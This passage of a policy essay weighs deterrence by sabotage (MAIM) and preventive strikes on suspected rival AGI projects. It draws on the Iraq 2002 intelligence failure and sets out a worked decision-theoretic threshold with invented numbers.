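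Vague threats can deter. But everyone would notice if the American power grid failed, whereas a government looking for an intelligence recursion would have to decide whether a collection of ambiguous signs amounted to one. Even a written red line may not settle this. Resolution 1441 set out what Iraq had to do, and governments still disagreed in March 2003 about whether it was complying.

### What a rival could see

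Jason Ross Arnold makes the fullest case that AI projects are hard to observe in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He imagines American analysts noticing that China is stockpiling advanced chips and concluding that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. They could also miss a new design that lets China do much more with the chips it has. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed far less equipment than its American competitors, and counting chips would not have given them much warning.

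Arnold also worries that if each government expects the other to attack once it believes a breakthrough is near, each has a reason to attack sooner. Spying may not ease their fears, because an agent checking on a rival's progress looks much like one stealing its methods.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to build superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had thought of MAIM. They believe inspections and regular talks would reduce the dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. MIRI points out that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation that it would need the inspections to detect.

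Hendrycks and Khoja expect international norms to become more accepting of sabotage, so that a government could more easily justify it. A further problem with the reply is that this change would also reduce an attacker's losses from a mistaken attack. In the earlier decision example, an attack made sense only if the suspicion was more than 62.5 per cent likely to be correct. If *F*, the extra loss from a mistaken attack, falls to zero because other governments forgive mistakes, the threshold drops to 40 per cent. Governments would then be willing to attack on weaker evidence.

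### Whether an attack would stop the project

Developers save copies of a model while training it, so they can return to an earlier copy if someone corrupts the latest. Sabotaging the hardware may also do less than people expect. MIRI cites an estimate that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, affected only about 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could rebuild its data centres or move the training elsewhere, and it might hide the new site better, as Iraq did after the Osiraq raid.

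In a large country, the number of targets is also a problem. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND Corporation researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money protecting its project, and might choose safer methods to avoid an attack. If it fortified its data centres and refused inspections anyway, others would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions".

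The first part of this reply is reasonable, but the last part repeats a mistake from Iraq. A peaceful country would also fortify its data centres if its rivals had announced that they might bomb them. Suppose an aggressive country would fortify them 95 per cent of the time and a peaceful one 80 per cent. Seeing the fortifications should raise the analyst's estimate of the probability that the country is aggressive only from 35 to 39 per cent.

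Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during the Iran war. A year earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had argued that nobody could defend above-ground data centres against hypersonic missiles. They thought burying one would take three to five times as long as building it normally and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The attacks are some evidence that above-ground data centres are exposed, especially since Iran is a much weaker military power than the United States or China. But damaging a few commercial sites is much easier than stopping a national AI project that can move its work to other buildings.

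The attacks also bring back the dual-use problem. Banks, hospitals and armed forces can all rent computers from the same cloud company, so an attacker can say that a data centre was serving the enemy's military, and outsiders will struggle to check. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argued in May that data infrastructure would connect the Pentagon's aircraft, missiles and drones, and called data "a strategic asset" (Fortune, 2026). He meant this as a reason to build more data centres. An enemy could cite the same argument as a reason to bomb them, but it would not be evidence of what the computers in a particular building were doing.

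### When states might attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines the factors that push states towards preventive war and applies them to AGI in three scenarios. It concludes that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

Most discussions of MAIM focus on a somewhat different danger. Wildeford and Delaney, for example, assume that the United States is ahead and that China threatens to sabotage it. If Burdette and Demelash are right, people should worry more about what the leading state does once it has AGI. That state might expect its new weapons to limit its losses in a war, and it would have an advantage to protect.

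The risk of war also depends on what leaders believe about AI. The newsletter Import AI summarizes the same research as finding that the race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". Advisers who help a leader understand how much is at stake may therefore also make that leader readier to attack. Chinese leaders may not yet think the stakes are so high. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, China is likely to follow American projects closely, but many influential people there doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence.

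*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports something similar from six runs of a RAND simulation in which participants advised an American president. They first learned from intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. Then an American company announced that it had passed a threshold it considered AGI, and asked the government for help.

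Participants in the six games had to judge technical claims they could not easily check. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Games with no real consequences can't show what a president would do. But the prospect of bypassing procedures is worrying, because the agencies also skipped their usual review by outside experts when they rushed to finish the 2002 estimate.

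MIRI describes other exercises in which the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both projects slowed down, but neither sabotage nor even bombing stopped AI development in any game MIRI's author had seen.

### Riding out the transition

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), published by RAND in April 2026, proposes an alternative in which the United States prepares to withstand a rival's advanced AI without trying to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make its own AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against new AI-enabled weapons.

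In the decision rule, this strategy lowers *L*, the harm the project would do. Suppose defences cost 10 and reduce the harm from a rival's project from 100 to 70. They are worth buying if the chance that the project exists is above one in three, so the analyst's estimate of 35 per cent is just enough. If there is no project, the government has wasted 10 but has not launched a mistaken strike. The defences also weaken the case for a strike. With *L* at 70 and the other numbers as in the first example, the threshold for a strike rises from 62.5 to 77 per cent.

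Frelinger and Mueller's plan conflicts directly with MAIM. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, while Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a hidden and heavily protected race would lead to panic. Which advice is better depends partly on whether any defence would work. Better-protected power grids and computer networks would help against a rival with somewhat better AI, but might do nothing against a real superintelligence, especially one that nobody controlled.

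### The threshold for an AI project

An attack that only delays a project prevents a smaller share of the harm, *s*. How much smaller depends on what the attacker does with the time. A two-year delay would be very valuable to a government that used it to negotiate a treaty or build defences. If the government did neither, the rival might finish two years later and do the same harm.

The table applies the rule from the Iraq example, *p* > (*C* + *F*) / (*sL* + *F*). All the numbers are invented.

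| Harm *L* | Share prevented *s* | Cost of attack *C* | Extra loss if mistaken *F* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 20 | 30 | 62.5% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 20 | 30 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 20 | 30 | 22% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 20 | 30 | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 20 | 1,030 | 34.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 1,020 | 30 | 52% |

In the second row, a strike makes no sense even if the government is certain that the project exists. The next two rows assess the same strike for someone who expects the project to end in catastrophe or permanent domination. A person who puts *L* at 10,000 would strike even if they saw only a 3 per cent chance that the project exists.

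The last two rows assume that the target has nuclear weapons and that an attack carries a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear war as bad as the project itself. If the target would go to war only when it was innocent, the extra 1,000 belongs in *F*, and the analyst's 35 per cent is just above the threshold. More probably, the target would be as ready to go to war over a bombed secret laboratory as over a bombed cloud service. In that case the extra 1,000 belongs in *C*, and her estimate is well below the threshold.

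Raising the stakes further would not change this much. Let *r* be the chance that the attack starts a war as harmful as the project. The attack then costs an additional *rL*, which grows along with *L*. When *L* is very large, the other numbers hardly matter and the rule becomes

*p* > *r* / *s*

With *r* at 10 per cent and *s* at 20, the threshold approaches 50 per cent, however terrible the project might be. If a strike is as likely to cause a nuclear war as to prevent the harm, no estimate can justify it. People who want to strike because the stakes are enormous therefore also need to show that the strike would probably work and probably not start a nuclear war.

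They also need to justify the 10,000, because *L* has to allow for the chance that the project comes to little. Stokes thinks a state with AGI would still have to find ways to turn it into power, and these might not work. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one country would get far enough ahead, since its rival could steal the model or stay only months behind. They also think nuclear weapons might still deter a state with superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a recursion could quickly turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. If the analyst thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that this particular project leads to permanent domination, and otherwise expects little harm, *L* is about 100 and the second row applies again.

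Covert sabotage needs less certainty than a strike. If it would prevent a tenth of a harm of 100, with a loss of 1 (*C*) in any case and a further loss of 3 if the suspicion is mistaken, the threshold is 31 per cent. An estimate of 35 per cent would then support sabotage but not a strike. However, sabotage may not stay covert. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack. Even a small chance of such a response would make *C* much larger than 1.

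### The danger of waiting too long

Before the 1991 war, American agencies underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme, and a government could likewise underestimate a rival's AI project. It might wait for proof until the rival had finished, and by then an attack would be useless or would provoke a far stronger enemy.

Suppose the harm is 1,000, a strike would prevent half of it, and *C* and *F* are both 100. The threshold is then one in three. The government can order a search that finds a real project 70 per cent of the time and never gives a false alarm. It will strike only if the search finds something.

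| | Estimate of 35% | Estimate of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from striking at once | 340 | 440 |
| Expected loss from never striking | 350 | 600 |
| Expected loss from searching first, if the project can't finish in the meantime | 252 | 432 |
| Searching first is best if the chance that a real project finishes in the meantime is below | 90% | 5% |

With an estimate of 35 per cent, the government should nearly always search first. At 60 per cent, it should search only if it is fairly sure that the project will not finish in the meantime, so the speed of AI progress matters a great deal. A three-month search would be safe if a recursion took two years, but far too slow in the "fast takeoff" that Arnold discusses, which might last only days.

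The danger of delay also makes exaggeration more tempting. An official who wants an attack can claim that only weeks are left, and nobody may be able to disprove it in time. A claimed deadline needs its own evidence, in addition to evidence that the project exists.

### How far Iraq is a guide

An intelligence agency assessing a suspected AI project could repeat some of the mistakes of 2002 almost unchanged. The analysts who judged Iraq had been badly surprised in 1991, and DeepSeek's model has already surprised American officials in a similar way, though less severely. Those officials may now be inclined to assume that China is hiding more. The chips and buildings are dual-use, and officials could again explain away every empty search as good concealment.

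China, the possible target, is very different from Iraq. Washington expected to defeat Iraq quickly and thought Iraq was years from a bomb. China already has nuclear weapons, and an American president might believe he had months or less to decide. The United States faced part of this problem in the early 1960s, when it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, as Hendrycks and colleagues recall. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

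Analysts also know much more about the leading AI laboratories than they knew about Iraq's supposed weapons plants. The laboratories belong to well-known companies that sell their products, and Chinese firms often publish their models for anyone to examine. Any dispute is therefore more likely to be about how advanced the AI work is and what the government intends to do with it than about whether it exists. Stokes argues that AGI has become a higher priority in Beijing but is not yet the central goal that it is in Silicon Valley.

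A government that suspects a hidden AI project also has options other than waiting or going to war. It can restrict chip exports, steal the technology, protect itself against the weapons it fears, or negotiate. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. MIRI suggests setting the limit well before an intelligence recursion, at the making of advanced chips or the building of very large data centres, which outsiders can observe more easily. That would delay some of the benefits of AI, but inspectors would have a better chance of catching a violation in time to respond without bombing.
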